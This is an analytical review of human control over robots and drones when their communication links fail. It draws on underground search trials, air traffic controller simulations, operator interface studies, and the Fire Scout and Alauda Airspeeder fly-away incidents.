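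In the last mission, an enemy plants a transmitter on a hospital ship so that it gives off the signals of a hostile vessel. In the report's comparison of two designs, a robot swarm that reacts to the signals at once attacks the ship, while one that must first identify the ship and obtain a human's consent does not. This illustrates the value of requiring consent, but the outcome follows from the way the two charts are drawn, since only one includes that requirement. The comparison doesn't address how often the identification step would be right. A lost link would prevent the swarm from obtaining consent, which would protect the hospital ship but also hold back a defence against a real attack.

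By 2020 the group had run the sailor mission with a person taking part, in two programming languages, and had laid out all four missions in the AUV Workbench. Brutzman and colleagues claim simulated evidence of correctness for all four, but on the same page they write that demonstrations of the method "are now needed for all missions". Elsewhere they leave automated testing of every possible choice to future work.

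Because a person supplied the answers, the sailor run can't show how long the search would take in rough water or how often the camera would miss a head among the waves. The simulator adds realistic motion, and could in principle measure how often a vehicle breaks a limit if somebody also modelled the vehicle's sensors and their errors. The report's results concern the logic of the orders, so they don't justify its conclusion that commanders can now keep control of distant robots where communications are denied or deceptive. The report itself recommends field experiments and a scheme for qualifying robots at four levels of difficulty, much as navies qualify sailors.

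### One operator and a team of robots underground

Rock blocks radio, so underground search is a natural test for robots that must operate on their own. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the Subterranean Challenge, a competition that ended in September 2021 in a cavern in Kentucky. Teams sent robots into unfamiliar tunnels and caves to find objects such as backpacks, drills and mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within 5 metres. The final course contained 40 objects, and each team could submit at most 45 reports in 60 minutes. The robots' detectors raised many false alarms, so a human had to check each find before submitting it.

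A team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tied for the top score and came second on a tie-break. Its robots choose where to explore, share maps and bid against one another for tasks. The operator can drive a robot by hand, give it a destination, or use what the team calls directed autonomy, in which the operator assigns a task or marks a region as a priority and leaves the remaining decisions to the robots. The team found directed autonomy the most effective. The robots also carry small radio relays, which they drop at the operator's request to extend the network deeper into the tunnels.

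Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, used this system to measure what the operator adds. Four of the 16 missions in the full title were earlier hour-long runs in natural caves in Queensland, which the researchers analysed afterwards without a comparison group. Operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes of those four hours, mostly to send them somewhere new. The team found 16 of 44 objects, two of which an operator identified by inspecting the map. Such light involvement suggested that the robots might do nearly as well alone.

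The controlled comparison consisted of the other 12 missions, run in six pairs at a test site in Brisbane. Each mission lasted 30 minutes and had 16 objects to find. The researchers changed the course each day with fencing, barriers and barrels, but both runs in a pair used the same course. Two expert operators took part, each with experience of about 100 runs. In one run of each pair, the operator could intervene at any time. In the other, he launched the robots and could then only confirm or reject what they reported. Most runs used two all-terrain robots and one four-legged robot.

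| Course | Operator | Found with operator in control | Found by robots alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 (four robots) | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Total of 96 | | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues report totals of 90 and 81, but their run-by-run lists add up to 90 and 79. The two missing from the second list are probably objects that the operator confirmed just after time ran out in one of the unsupervised runs. The researchers say they did not score these.

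Seven of the 11 extra objects come from a single pair of runs. On the second course, an added obstacle created a narrow gap, and the unsupervised robots got stuck in front of it. They found six objects in the first 12.5 minutes, then nothing for almost 13 minutes, and finished with seven. With the operator's help, the robots got past the same place and found 14. A timeout in a mission order could have made the robots give up on the gap, but it wouldn't have helped them get through. In another unsupervised run on that course, the robots also found 14 objects, so their ability to cope without help seems to have varied considerably between runs.

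Without that pair the scores are 76 and 72 out of 80. Across all six pairs, three favour the operator and three are ties. If the operator made no difference, three untied pairs would all favour the same side a quarter of the time. The course may also have been too easy to distinguish good runs from very good ones, since both runs in the last pair found everything. The natural caves were far harder. So the trial doesn't establish that an operator raises the average score, though it gives a clear example of an operator rescuing a mission.

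The runs with an operator in control also covered more ground, about 17,700 square metres compared with 15,900, but they were not consistently quicker. In the first pair, where both runs found 15 objects, the guided robots detected the last object nearly nine minutes sooner, but in the last pair the unsupervised robots finished nearly four minutes sooner.

The operator took an average of 103 seconds to review a detection when he was steering the robots and 68 seconds when he wasn't. In the first run, a robot detected the survivor mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't review the picture until almost 11 minutes in and reported the mannequin shortly before the 14-minute mark. In the unsupervised run on the same course, the robots took over four minutes to find the mannequin, but the operator reported it before the eight-minute mark.

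The order of the runs may explain part of that gap. Each operator did the hands-on run first, so he had already seen the objects on that course by the second. Robinson and colleagues also point out that nobody had told the operators to report quickly. Those minutes would still matter a great deal to a real rescue team.

### Why the operators intervened

When the operators were free to intervene, they left the robots in directed autonomy for 70% of the time and drove them by hand for about two minutes per run. In interviews, they said they stepped in to save time, to send robots first to areas that looked promising, to keep the robots from duplicating one another's work, and to get them through rough ground and narrow gaps.

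Most of these reasons concern efficiency. If the link had failed, the robots would have taken longer or explored in a worse order, which the operator could have accepted. Difficult terrain was the exception, because there the robots sometimes couldn't do without help. An operator who expects to lose contact could therefore put her priorities into the mission order and keep the robots away from passages where they have needed a driver before.

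Watching the unsupervised runs made the operators less inclined to intervene. One concluded that it was best to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". In an earlier cave run, he had also seen operators who didn't trust the robots' own driving take over, roll the robots and damage the hardware. Even after successful missions, the operators still found some of the robots' choices hard to understand, which can make it hard to decide from a few delayed status messages whether a robot needs help.

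Both were experienced members of the team that had built the system, so a fire crew using it for the first time may not share their confidence.

### The link never failed

The unsupervised runs usefully approximate a robot that can't receive commands, but they don't reproduce a lost link. The researchers had placed radio relays around the course beforehand because the robots couldn't decide where to drop them. The robots therefore kept sending pictures and positions to the operator, who could confirm finds while the robots were still exploring. In a real tunnel beyond radio range, a robot would have to come back into range before the operator could confirm its finds.

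A rough estimate from the published detection times is that the unsupervised robots would have lost five of their 79 finds if they had needed the last five minutes of each run to return, and 16, or one in five, if they had needed ten. This assumes that every robot gets back. A robot that falls into a ditch delivers none of its finds unless it has already passed its data to another robot.

The trial provides even less evidence about limits. A safety observer followed each robot and could press an emergency stop if the robot was about to damage itself, a building or a person. Robinson and colleagues count two safety events in the runs with an operator in control and three in the others. One robot tried to climb a steep ramp, one fell into a ditch, one got caught on equipment, one fell over and one pulled on temporary fencing. The reported rates are one stop per 563 and one per 371 minutes of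 robot time, respectively. These seem too favourable by a factor of two, because 19 robots running for 30 minutes each add up to only 570 minutes per condition. The rates would then be about one per 285 and one per 190 minutes, and with so few events the difference between them means little.

The researchers did not count a sixth incident. In one of the unsupervised runs, a robot entered the staging area, which they had meant to close off, and a person standing nearby had to stop it. The team closed the gap in the course, and the robot carried on. The researchers treated this as a mistake in setting up the course, which is fair for their purposes, but it is the most informative event of the 12 runs for an operator who relies on keep-out zones.

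A geofence could have kept the robot out of the staging area and perhaps away from the fencing. It would not have helped with the ramp, the ditch or the fall, where the robot had to judge the ground in front of it. An operator who sends such a team beyond radio range therefore loses the observers as well as the link, and has to replace the observers with on-board checks that were not tested in this trial.

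Testing those checks would require a quite different trial, in which researchers give each robot a written limit, cut the link, and give the robot a reason to break the limit, for example by putting an object just inside a keep-out zone. They would count encounters with the limit rather than missions, since a robot that spends 30 minutes far from a fence provides no evidence about whether it would respect the fence. To show with 95% confidence that a robot breaks a limit in fewer than one encounter in a hundred, they would need about 300 independent encounters without a breach. At one encounter per run, that is 25 times as many runs as Robinson and colleagues carried out. Several encounters per run, or a simulator checked against real robots, would make such a trial more practical.

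### Returning to contact on a schedule

When they lose contact, the CSIRO team's robots can stop exploring and travel towards the base until they have uploaded all their data and downloaded whatever is waiting for them. They also exchange data when they come within range of one another, so one robot can carry data to and from the base for several. Any robot can then continue exploring a tunnel branch that another had to leave.

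An operator gains more from such trips if she knows when to expect them. iHERO and MoRoCo, two schemes for coordinating exploring robots, limit how old the operator's information may become by making robots return to contact. This is an operational constraint in the full sense, since the robot can observe it with no link at all. It needs a clock and an estimate of how long the way back will take. It has to turn round when

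time since last contact + travel time back + safety margin ≥ maximum age

The rule resembles the "bingo fuel" check on a drone's battery, except that the limit is the time the robot is allowed to spend out of contact. Underground, the estimate for the return trip is often fairly good because the robot has just driven the route. It fails if the robot gets stuck or something blocks the way back.

An illustration shows what the limit costs in exploration. Across all the unsupervised runs in Brisbane, the robots averaged about a quarter of a metre per second, including stops. Suppose a robot moves at that speed, the operator's information may be at most 20 minutes old, and unexplored ground begins some distance beyond the edge of the radio network. Ignoring the safety margin,

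share of time spent exploring = 1 − 2 × distance / (speed × maximum age)

| Distance beyond the network | Exploring, 20-minute limit | Exploring, 40-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 83% | 92% |
| 50 m | 67% | 83% |
| 75 m | 50% | 75% |
| 100 m | 33% | 67% |
| 150 m | 0% | 50% |

With the 20-minute limit, a robot that has to go 150 metres spends all its time travelling, so the limit also acts as a keep-in zone. In an earlier example, a silent vehicle could get no farther than its speed multiplied by its timer. A vehicle that has to be back when the timer expires can go only half as far.

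Relays extend the network, so each figure in the table applies to ground farther out. If a robot drops a relay that extends the network by 50 metres, ground that was 100 metres beyond the edge is now 50 metres beyond it, and the share of time spent exploring rises from 33% to 67%.

A second robot can also act as a courier. Suppose one robot stays at the unexplored ground, 100 metres out, while another shuttles between it and the network. The courier takes 400 seconds each way, so it collects data every 800 seconds. The data are already 400 seconds old on delivery, and by the time the next batch arrives they are 1,200 seconds old, which is the 20-minute limit. The explorer can work without a break, whereas two robots that each made their own trips would together do only two-thirds as much exploring. At 75 metres the two arrangements are equal, and at shorter distances the robots explore more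 without a courier. If the courier breaks down, the explorer has to notice that it is late and leave in time to deliver the data itself within the limit.

A shorter limit gives the operator fresher information and lets her change the orders sooner, because new orders reach the robots on the same trips. It also helps her notice trouble. If she has no agreed return time, a robot that stays silent for half an hour may be working well or stuck. If it was due back after 20 minutes, she knows that something has gone wrong and roughly how far away the robot can be. How short the limit should be depends on what she would do with an early warning. A crew with a spare robot, or with rescuers ready to go in, can act on one, but a crew that could do nothing until the end of the mission would give up exploration for very little benefit.

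## Experiments with operators and air traffic controllers

A robot's crew can use a return schedule to know when to expect it. In busy airspace, people outside the crew also need to know what a robot will do after it loses contact. When a drone loses its link there, an air traffic controller has to keep every other aircraft out of its way, although the controller did not write the drone's fallback behaviour and can't change it.

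Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *UAS Contingency Management*, tested how much the choice of fallback behaviour matters to controllers. In this NASA simulation, 12 retired controllers with an average of 25 years' experience handled busy traffic over Southern California, in airspace they had all worked before. One of the aircraft was a slow drone similar to the military Predator. In the baseline runs it simply followed its flight plan. In the others it did one of four things, which the controllers later ranked:

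| Event | What the drone did | Controllers' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Stayed on its route and returned to its planned altitude after 1 minute | 1 (best) |
| Lost link | Turned back after 8 minutes | 2 |
| Lost link | Turned back after 1 minute | 3 |
| Drop in oil pressure | Descended about 10,000 feet at once to land at an air base inside the sector | 4 |

Each controller worked all five conditions twice, in 17-minute runs. The researchers counted losses of separation, in which two aircraft come within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. They also measured how quickly controllers accepted aircraft from neighbouring sectors and how long each aircraft took to cross the sector, and asked the controllers about their workload.

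None of these measures differed significantly between conditions. Other aircraft took about 460 seconds to cross the sector whatever the drone did. Yet the controllers ranked the conditions in the same order for safety, efficiency and workload. They preferred the drone to manoeuvre as little as possible and, if it had to turn, to turn later.

The lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the procedures are equally safe. The published averages imply 20 losses of separation in the 24 runs where the drone turned back after a minute, and 11 in the 24 runs with an emergency landing. A study in which the difference between 20 and 11 isn't significant could miss a large effect. The emergency landing also had the fewest losses of any condition, although the controllers liked it least.

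Fern and colleagues give further reasons for caution. They ran no trials without a drone, so the drone's presence may have raised the workload in every trial. They used a single traffic pattern with no planned conflicts, and tested mostly procedures that operators had designed to disturb traffic as little as possible. Without a deliberately disruptive procedure for comparison, they couldn't tell whether their measures would have detected a disruption. The controllers were also accustomed to slow aircraft, because police helicopters often cross that sector.

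### How much warning controllers need

*Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020), a US Federal Aviation Administration study, examined how much time controllers need to prepare for the next move of a drone that has lost its link to its operator. Ten working controllers each handled 14 half-hour scenarios in simulated high-altitude airspace. In 12 of them, a drone lost its link and later left its planned route. Its transponder, which identifies it on radar, switched to a code that means "lost link". The controller learned the new route one or four minutes later, and the drone turned two or four minutes after that.

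In the meantime, the controller had to enter the new route into the air traffic computer so that neighbouring sectors would know about it. How long this took depended heavily on how the route arrived:

| How the controller received the route | Average time until the final entry | Controllers' rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's pilot read it out by radio | 228 s | 4.0 |
| A colleague handed over a written copy | 110 s | 7.2 |
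| It appeared on the screen, ready to accept | 63 s | 9.9 |

When the drone turned after only two minutes, many controllers had not finished entering the route, especially if the pilot had read it out. The slowest entry took over ten minutes, though nearly all took seven or less. One controller never entered the route because he didn't notice the small marker for it on his screen.

Thompson and colleagues suggest that controllers should receive the route within two minutes, and that the drone should not turn for at least four minutes after that. The two-minute figure is a judgement, since the experiment tested only one and four minutes. Controllers preferred to receive the route after one minute, except when the pilot read it out. In that case, they rated overall safety at 6.9 out of 10 after one minute, compared with 8.5 after four. Some said one minute gave them too little time to prepare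 for a long message on a busy radio frequency.

The ratings don't clearly favour four minutes before the turn either. With four minutes rather than two, controllers reported a lower workload from the lost link and thought they had resolved it more safely, but they rated the overall safety of the traffic slightly lower, at 8.4 instead of 8.7. The late entries are a better argument for the longer wait. They also suggest that four minutes may be too short when a pilot reads out the route, since the average entry then took nearly that long. According to the report, around seven minutes may give controllers the best chance to prepare.

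Such a rule is an operational constraint on the drone. If the route takes the full two minutes to reach the controller, the drone may not turn for six minutes after it signals a lost link. A small jet like the one in the simulation, cruising at 330 knots, covers 33 nautical miles in that time. If its fallback behaviour is to fly home the way it came, it has to cover those miles twice, which uses 12 minutes of fuel. If the operator leaves this fuel out of the energy limit, the aircraft may have to turn early.

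The researchers also chose to trigger the turn at a named point on the drone's existing route rather than with a timer, because a controller can enter a known point at once. With a timer, the place where the drone turns depends on its speed and the wind, so the controller may have to correct the entry several times.

The experimenters could time each link failure so that the drone reached its turning point when they wanted. A real link may fail a mile before the turning point, which would leave the controller with almost no warning. A mission order could prevent this by requiring the drone to skip any turning point less than six minutes ahead and turn at the next one.

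The experiment was easier than real work in some ways. The controllers knew both delays before each run, only one drone lost its link at a time, and some found the traffic lighter than in their own jobs. But they worked without the assistant that many of them would normally have. Only three losses of separation occurred in the study, none involving the drone that had lost its link, so the recommendations are based on entry times and opinions rather than a measured reduction in danger.

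### A known route can still be a bad one

Near an airport, aircraft fly closer together and controllers have less room to move them. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulation in which ten working controllers handled traffic in pairs around a simplified Oakland airport in California, with one responsible for arrivals and the other for departures. None had dealt with drones at work. The researchers added lost-link instructions to the standard arrival and departure procedures that crewed aircraft also use.

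After 15 half-hour runs, the controllers ranked the situations by difficulty:

| Situation | Average rank (1 = easiest) |
|---|---|
| No lost link | 1.0 |
| Arriving drone lands as planned, with the traffic | 2.8 |
| Departing drone returns to the airport | 3.5 |
| Departing drone circles once, then returns | 3.9 |
| Passing drone diverts to a nearby airport | 5.2 |
| Two drones lose their links | 5.4 |
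| Arriving drone lands against the traffic | 6.2 |

In the hardest situation, the drone's operator had filed an approach that suited the forecast wind, but after the drone lost its link, the wind changed and the airport reversed the direction of its traffic. The drone followed its instructions and landed towards the oncoming traffic. Controllers held departures on the ground to make room, and about 20 aircraft took off per run instead of about 26.

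The lost-link procedure was fixed and the controllers knew it, but it was unsuitable after the wind changed, and nobody could update it. The drone's instructions included an alternative for a tailwind beyond its limits, but the tailwind in the simulation was too light to trigger it. An alternative that depended on the direction of traffic would have been more useful. The drone would need to learn that direction without its command link, perhaps from the recorded information that airports broadcast to pilots.

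The extra circle gave controllers more time before a departing drone came back, but its value remains unclear. Controllers lost separation five times in runs with the circle and eight times in runs without it, too few for a statistical test, yet they ranked the circle as slightly harder.

This study did find an effect on workload. Controllers rated their workload at 5.2 out of 10 just after a drone with a lost link entered their sector, compared with 3.9 otherwise. They gave a rating every three minutes, whereas the NASA controllers rated each run only after it ended, which could have hidden a brief peak. This difference in method can't fully explain the different results, because the high-altitude study also asked every three minutes and found no reliable increase while controllers were waiting to learn the drone's route.

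All ten controllers agreed that the standard procedures were a workable way to tell them what a drone would do. However, they rarely looked up the instructions during the runs, because they could still ask the drone's pilot by radio. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well the written instructions would work if the controller couldn't reach the pilot either.

### Why the best route may be the wrong choice

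Controllers can't instruct a drone that has lost its link. They can only move other aircraft, so they need to know where the drone is going. Thompson and colleagues describe earlier FAA research in which controllers cared more about knowing which procedure the drone would follow than about having it follow a particular one.

Suppose a drone's on-board planner finds a route home that is five minutes shorter than the one its operator filed. The controller doesn't know about the new route, so she clears a wide area around the drone and delays ten other aircraft by two minutes each. The drone saves five minutes, but the other aircraft lose 20 in total. A planner that minimises only the drone's own flight time would still choose the shorter route.

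This is an argument against letting a drone in shared airspace choose a new route after it loses its link, even if a run-time monitor keeps it within its fixed limits. The argument is weaker when the link fails in one direction only, so that the drone can't receive commands but can still report its position and plans. It could then send its new route to the controller's screen, which was the quickest method in the high-altitude study, and wait several minutes before turning. If the drone can't transmit, the filed plan is the better default. Both the NASA and the Oakland controllers found a drone that stayed on its plan the easiest to handle, provided the plan still suited the traffic.

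### Operators who see only part of what happens

Controllers can see the drone on radar but may not know its plan. The drone's operators usually know the plan, but a poor link can leave them with outdated information about what the drone is doing. If several people share the work, they may also have different information.

In *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021) first ran experiments over a good communication link. Twenty-eight students worked in pairs, using a web page to direct nine simulated robots. Each pair had eight minutes to move six objects to a goal area. Half of the students tried four versions of the display, and the other half tried four ways of communicating with their partner.

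The students reported the best awareness and the most trust when they could see each robot's status both beside the robot and in a summary at the edge of the screen. They also said they did best when they could both talk to each other and see each other's commands on the screen. But neither the display nor the way they communicated significantly affected their scores. The researchers suspect that practice hid any effect, since most pairs improved from one run to the next. People in the NASA study also had clear preferences that their performance figures didn't reflect.

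Another 20 students then worked alone, each completing a smaller version of the task six times, with gaps of 0 to 2.5 seconds between screen updates. Patel and colleagues measured how long the task took and asked about workload and discomfort. They concluded that most people could work comfortably with gaps of up to half a second, but that gaps of 2 seconds or more were hard to ignore. For their experiments with pairs, they chose gaps of 0.25 and 2.25 seconds, and in some runs one partner had much longer gaps than the other.

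Uneven links are risky when two people can command the same robot. In this system, the robot goes to the last destination it received. If that destination came from the partner whose picture lags more, the robot may follow an instruction based on a situation that has already changed.

A "last command wins" rule would be even worse for operational constraints. One operator might add a keep-out zone around a diver, and her partner, whose screen doesn't show it yet, might then send an older set of limits that leaves it out. It would usually be safer for the robot to keep both operators' limits until someone explicitly removes one. The robot should also tell the operators if the combined limits make the mission impossible, for example because one operator's keep-in zone lies inside the other's keep-out zone.

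The experiment has little bearing on long outages. The longest gap was 2.5 seconds, the robots were simulated, and the participants were students who had never used the interface. An operator who has heard nothing for 20 minutes has to work out what happened in the meantime, which is much harder than waiting for the next picture.

### Giving orders as goals, plans and constraints

An operator who expects outages needs to give instructions that remain useful while she is out of contact. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) takes its approach from team sports. A coach can call a complicated play in a few words because the players have already learned it. The players then decide on the details within the limits of the play.

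*Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) describes *delegation interfaces*, in which the supervisor and the machine share a model that breaks each large task into smaller ones. The supervisor can give a brief instruction about the whole task or specify the details that matter to her.

Suppose an operator sends a drone to inspect a wind farm. She could give it a goal, such as photographing every turbine by noon, and let it decide how to do so. She could give it a plan, such as starting with the northern row and working south. Or she could add a constraint, such as staying at least 200 metres from the maintenance ship.

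The operator needs to know something different for each kind of instruction. To set a goal, she needs to know whether the drone can plan well enough to reach it. To give a detailed plan, she needs to know the conditions along the way. To set a constraint, she has to anticipate what the drone will do within it. For example, the drone might avoid the ship by flying behind a row of turbines whose towers block its radio signal, in which case her constraint would have caused a lost link.

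An interface could show the operator the drone's likely route, and where it might lose contact, before she approves the constraint. Ready-made plays could also come with limits that specialists have already tested. A busy operator would then have fewer choices to make, but these limits can become outdated, as the drone's approach to Oakland did.

Miller and Parasuraman describe a prototype for planning drone missions and work through an example of its use. This makes a good case that people could give instructions this way, but it can't show whether they would choose good limits.

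### Nobody in these experiments chose the limits

In the NASA and FAA simulations, researchers wrote the lost-link procedures beforehand, and the controllers dealt with the consequences. The students who moved objects gave commands but did not set limits for the robot to follow later. None of these experiments tested whether operators choose sound limits or foresee their effects. The underground trials give some reason to doubt that they do, since even experts who had helped build the robots found some of the robots' choices hard to understand.

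Researchers could test this directly in a simulator. They would give operators a mission, a map and a description of the vehicle, and ask them to choose its zones, link timeout and fallback behaviour. Before the mission starts, each operator would predict how it will end under several faults, such as a ten-minute outage or a strong current. The researchers would then simulate the mission many times with that operator's settings.

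Researchers could count how often the vehicle caused harm while staying within its limits, which would suggest that the limits were too loose, and how often a limit ended a mission that would otherwise have finished safely, which would suggest that it was too tight. The most useful comparison would be between the operators' limits and a standard set prepared by specialists. If the operators' limits worked no better, operators should probably change the standard set only for a stated reason.

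Such a study would need more people than the studies above. Suppose operators normally predict the outcome correctly 60% of the time, and a better interface raises this to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 80 independent predictions from each group. They could ask each person for several predictions, but one person's predictions tend to be right or wrong together, so eight from each of ten people would provide less information than 80 independent predictions.

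The same simulator could test how well operators regain awareness after an outage. When the link returns, the researchers would ask the operator where the vehicle is, what it has done and which limits it is close to, and record how long a correct answer takes. The FAA studies relied on controllers' own ratings of their awareness, which can miss the most serious failures because a person who has overlooked something, like the controller who didn't notice the marker for the new route, may feel fully informed.

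## Records from systems in service

Operators of working systems can't choose when a link fails or make sure that the fallback behaviour runs, as experimenters can. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter nearly 24 feet long, at its Patuxent River air station in Maryland. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reported that it was due to fly a preprogrammed route over Webster Field, an annex of the station. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the operators lost the link about 75 minutes after takeoff.

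### A return procedure that did not run

A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said that a program should have made the Fire Scout return to the airfield immediately and land when communications failed. Instead it flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the restricted airspace around Washington, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. (FlightGlobal gives the distance as 32 kilometres, or 20 nautical miles, but 20 nautical miles is 37 kilometres, or about 23 miles, as in other accounts.) The crew switched to another ground control station, regained control about 40 miles from the capital and landed the helicopter at Webster Field. Flying found no reports of conflicts with crewed aircraft.

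The return procedure could run without a link, but it depended on working flight software. The Navy told FlightGlobal that a software anomaly had "allowed the aircraft not to follow its preprogrammed flight procedures". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) also mentions an "unfortunate user action", which does not appear in the statement FlightGlobal quoted. If an operator's mistake triggered the fault, the procedure also depended on the crew's actions.

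The excursion ended because a second ground station worked. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010), citing CNN, gives its length as about 20 minutes, while Security Magazine's *When Drones Go Crazy!* (2010) gives half an hour. These times imply an average speed of 69 or 46 miles per hour, so the aircraft could have flown the remaining 40 miles straight to Washington in 35 to 52 minutes. It might have had enough fuel, since the Navy wanted the Fire Scout to be able to fly 110 nautical miles out and stay there for three hours.

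A keep-in zone enforced by a separate unit, like NASA's Safeguard, would not have depended on the faulty software. But if the unit cut the power at 2,000 feet and 69 miles per hour, the helicopter would travel roughly 340 metres forward as it fell, ignoring air resistance, so the unit would have to act at least that far inside the edge of the test range. A spinning rotor might also carry the helicopter further or in another direction.

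The Navy restricted the fleet's operations and modified the software. It expected to resume flying in early September, but the Fire Scout did not fly again until 10 October, according to a later FlightGlobal article.

The incident is hard to find in the programme's official reports. The US Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2010) for the Fire Scout lists Captain Tim Dunigan, who had described the incident to Aviation Week, as the responsible officer. Its executive summary omits the incident and describes the programme as having "no significant software issues at this time", although it adds that flight tests had found deficiencies that would need another software build. The 2011 assessment by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, doesn't mention the incident either. The public explanation therefore comes mainly from what Navy officials told reporters, and "software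 anomaly" is too vague for another designer to learn much from.

### Limits that the aircraft could not observe

Investigators published far more about the Alauda Airspeeder Mk II, a 95-kilogram electric quadcopter built by an Australian company as a three-quarter-scale version of a planned racing aircraft. On 4 July 2019 the company flew it in front of about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reconstructed the flight from video, because the aircraft carried no flight recorder. According to AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates UK aviation, had issued an exemption for the flight the day before, subject to several limits:

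| Limit | What it depended on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in a display area of about 90 by 450 m | The pilot's eyesight and spotters | Parts of two passes were in the safety buffer; the aircraft later crashed 700 m outside its area |
| Fly no higher than 20 m | The pilot's judgement; the promised altitude display was missing | Kept until control was lost, then about 8,000 ft (2,400 m) |
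| Fly no faster than 11 m/s | The pilot's judgement, without a speed display | Average 12.9 m/s, maximum 25 m/s |
| Stay within 150 m of the pilot | The pilot's judgement; nobody stood at the 150 m point | Kept until control was lost |

All these limits existed only in documents. The Airspeeder had no satellite navigation, so it could not enforce a geofence or fly home, and the company had not fitted any other device to keep it within the limits. If the pilot lost control, the only safeguard was a kill switch that another crew member had to operate by radio.

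About 65 seconds after takeoff, the aircraft began a climbing left turn and stopped responding to the pilot. Its software kept the last throttle setting and leveled the aircraft, as the company had designed it to do when the link failed. Since the throttle was set for a climb, the aircraft rose at about 2,000 feet per minute. The pilot told the colleague beside him, who tried the kill switch without success, and then told the guests to take cover.

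The climb lasted just over four minutes and took the Airspeeder into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When the battery ran down, the aircraft fell into a wheat field, 40 metres from occupied houses on the edge of Chichester. Nobody was hurt. The wind was light, and the AAIB thought a stronger wind could well have carried the aircraft over the city.

The AAIB could not establish exactly why the link failed, but thought either radio interference or a fault in the on-board control system was likely. The transmitter was set to 10 milliwatts, a hundredth of the power the company had used in Australia, and used a frequency that the UK did not permit for airborne use. The company had taken the control box from a second Airspeeder that had landed hard the day before, and had installed it without a detailed inspection.

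The kill switch was a poor safeguard whatever the cause. It used a different frequency from the flight controls, but the crew had not checked its signal across the display area. It sent nothing back to the ground, so if it failed after takeoff, nobody would know until they needed it. The designers had also wired it to leave the flight controller running if the switch failed, so that a fault in the switch would not bring down a healthy aircraft. As a result, the crew could not use a failed switch to bring down an aircraft that was out of control.

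Even a working switch might have been too slow. An object falling from 20 metres takes 2.02 seconds to land, ignoring air resistance. At the permitted 11 metres per second, the aircraft would travel 22 metres in that time. The safety buffer was 45 metres wide, so the crew would have had

(45 − 22) / 11 ≈ 2.1 seconds

to notice the problem and cut the power. At 25 metres per second, the highest speed AAIB estimated, the fall alone covers 50 metres, more than the whole buffer. To keep the aircraft from reaching the guests' viewing platform, 75 metres from the display area, the crew would have had about one second.

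The company's procedure could not be completed in that time. The pilot had to repeat the word "dark" over the radio while spotters looked for people nearby. He would then try to regain the link, perhaps by moving closer. If that didn't work, he would say "kill", and somebody would have to type a command into a laptop.

The AAIB considered it safer to cut the power automatically as soon as the link failed, which would have dropped the aircraft in an area kept clear of people. The company had wanted to give the pilot a chance to regain control. A short link timeout could allow this, but at 11 metres per second it could last no more than 2.1 seconds if the aircraft was to land inside the buffer. Any longer outage would destroy the aircraft at the company's expense, but the alternative put uninvolved people in Chichester at risk.

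In its safety case, the company rated the possible consequences of a lost link as catastrophic but the likelihood as "improbable", and it did not consider what would happen if the kill switch also failed. It also listed a return to home as one response to a fly-away, although the aircraft had no such function. The regulator, the CAA, noticed that the Airspeeder lacked a geofence and an automatic return. It made the company lower the maximum height and enlarge the safety margin, but did not inspect the aircraft before approving the flight.

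Two other incidents in the AAIB report show how fallback behaviours can fail. A DJI Matrice M600 drone had a compass error and reverted to manual flight. By the time the pilot realised that it wasn't obeying the command to return home, the drone was out of sight, and it drifted until it hit the roof of a house. In May 2020, the operators of a 25-kilogram experimental aircraft in Latvia lost control of it with enough fuel on board to fly for another 90 hours, or 6,300 kilometres at its speed of about 70 kilometres per hour. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport while they looked for the aircraft, which was found in a tree 13 days later. An independent timer that cut the engine would have limited how far it could fly.

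### How often links fail

Accidents like these are rare relative to lost links, for which published figures are sparse and hard to compare. Two Fire Scouts deployed on the frigate USS Halyburton in 2011 completed 29 of their 58 assigned missions, according to UAS Vision, which reproduced press coverage of a DOT&E report. Another nine ended early because of in-flight failures, and ten did not achieve all their tasks. Some of the remaining ten may never have launched, since, according to the report, an unreliable ground station and data link delayed launches. The testers wrote that the main and backup links dropped out unexpectedly even in ideal conditions, and that the crew then had to re-establish the link or abort the mission.

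The Navy objected to DOT&E's counting method. Breaking Defense (2011) reported that Rear Admiral Shannon rejected the idea that a five-minute dropout made a five-hour mission incomplete. In his example, the link works for 98.3% of the flight, but the mission counts as a failure. Both measures can be useful, and an operator who wants a few hours of video can tolerate a five-minute gap. But neither measure records what the robot did during the gap, which matters to someone who needs to know whether it will obey its limits.

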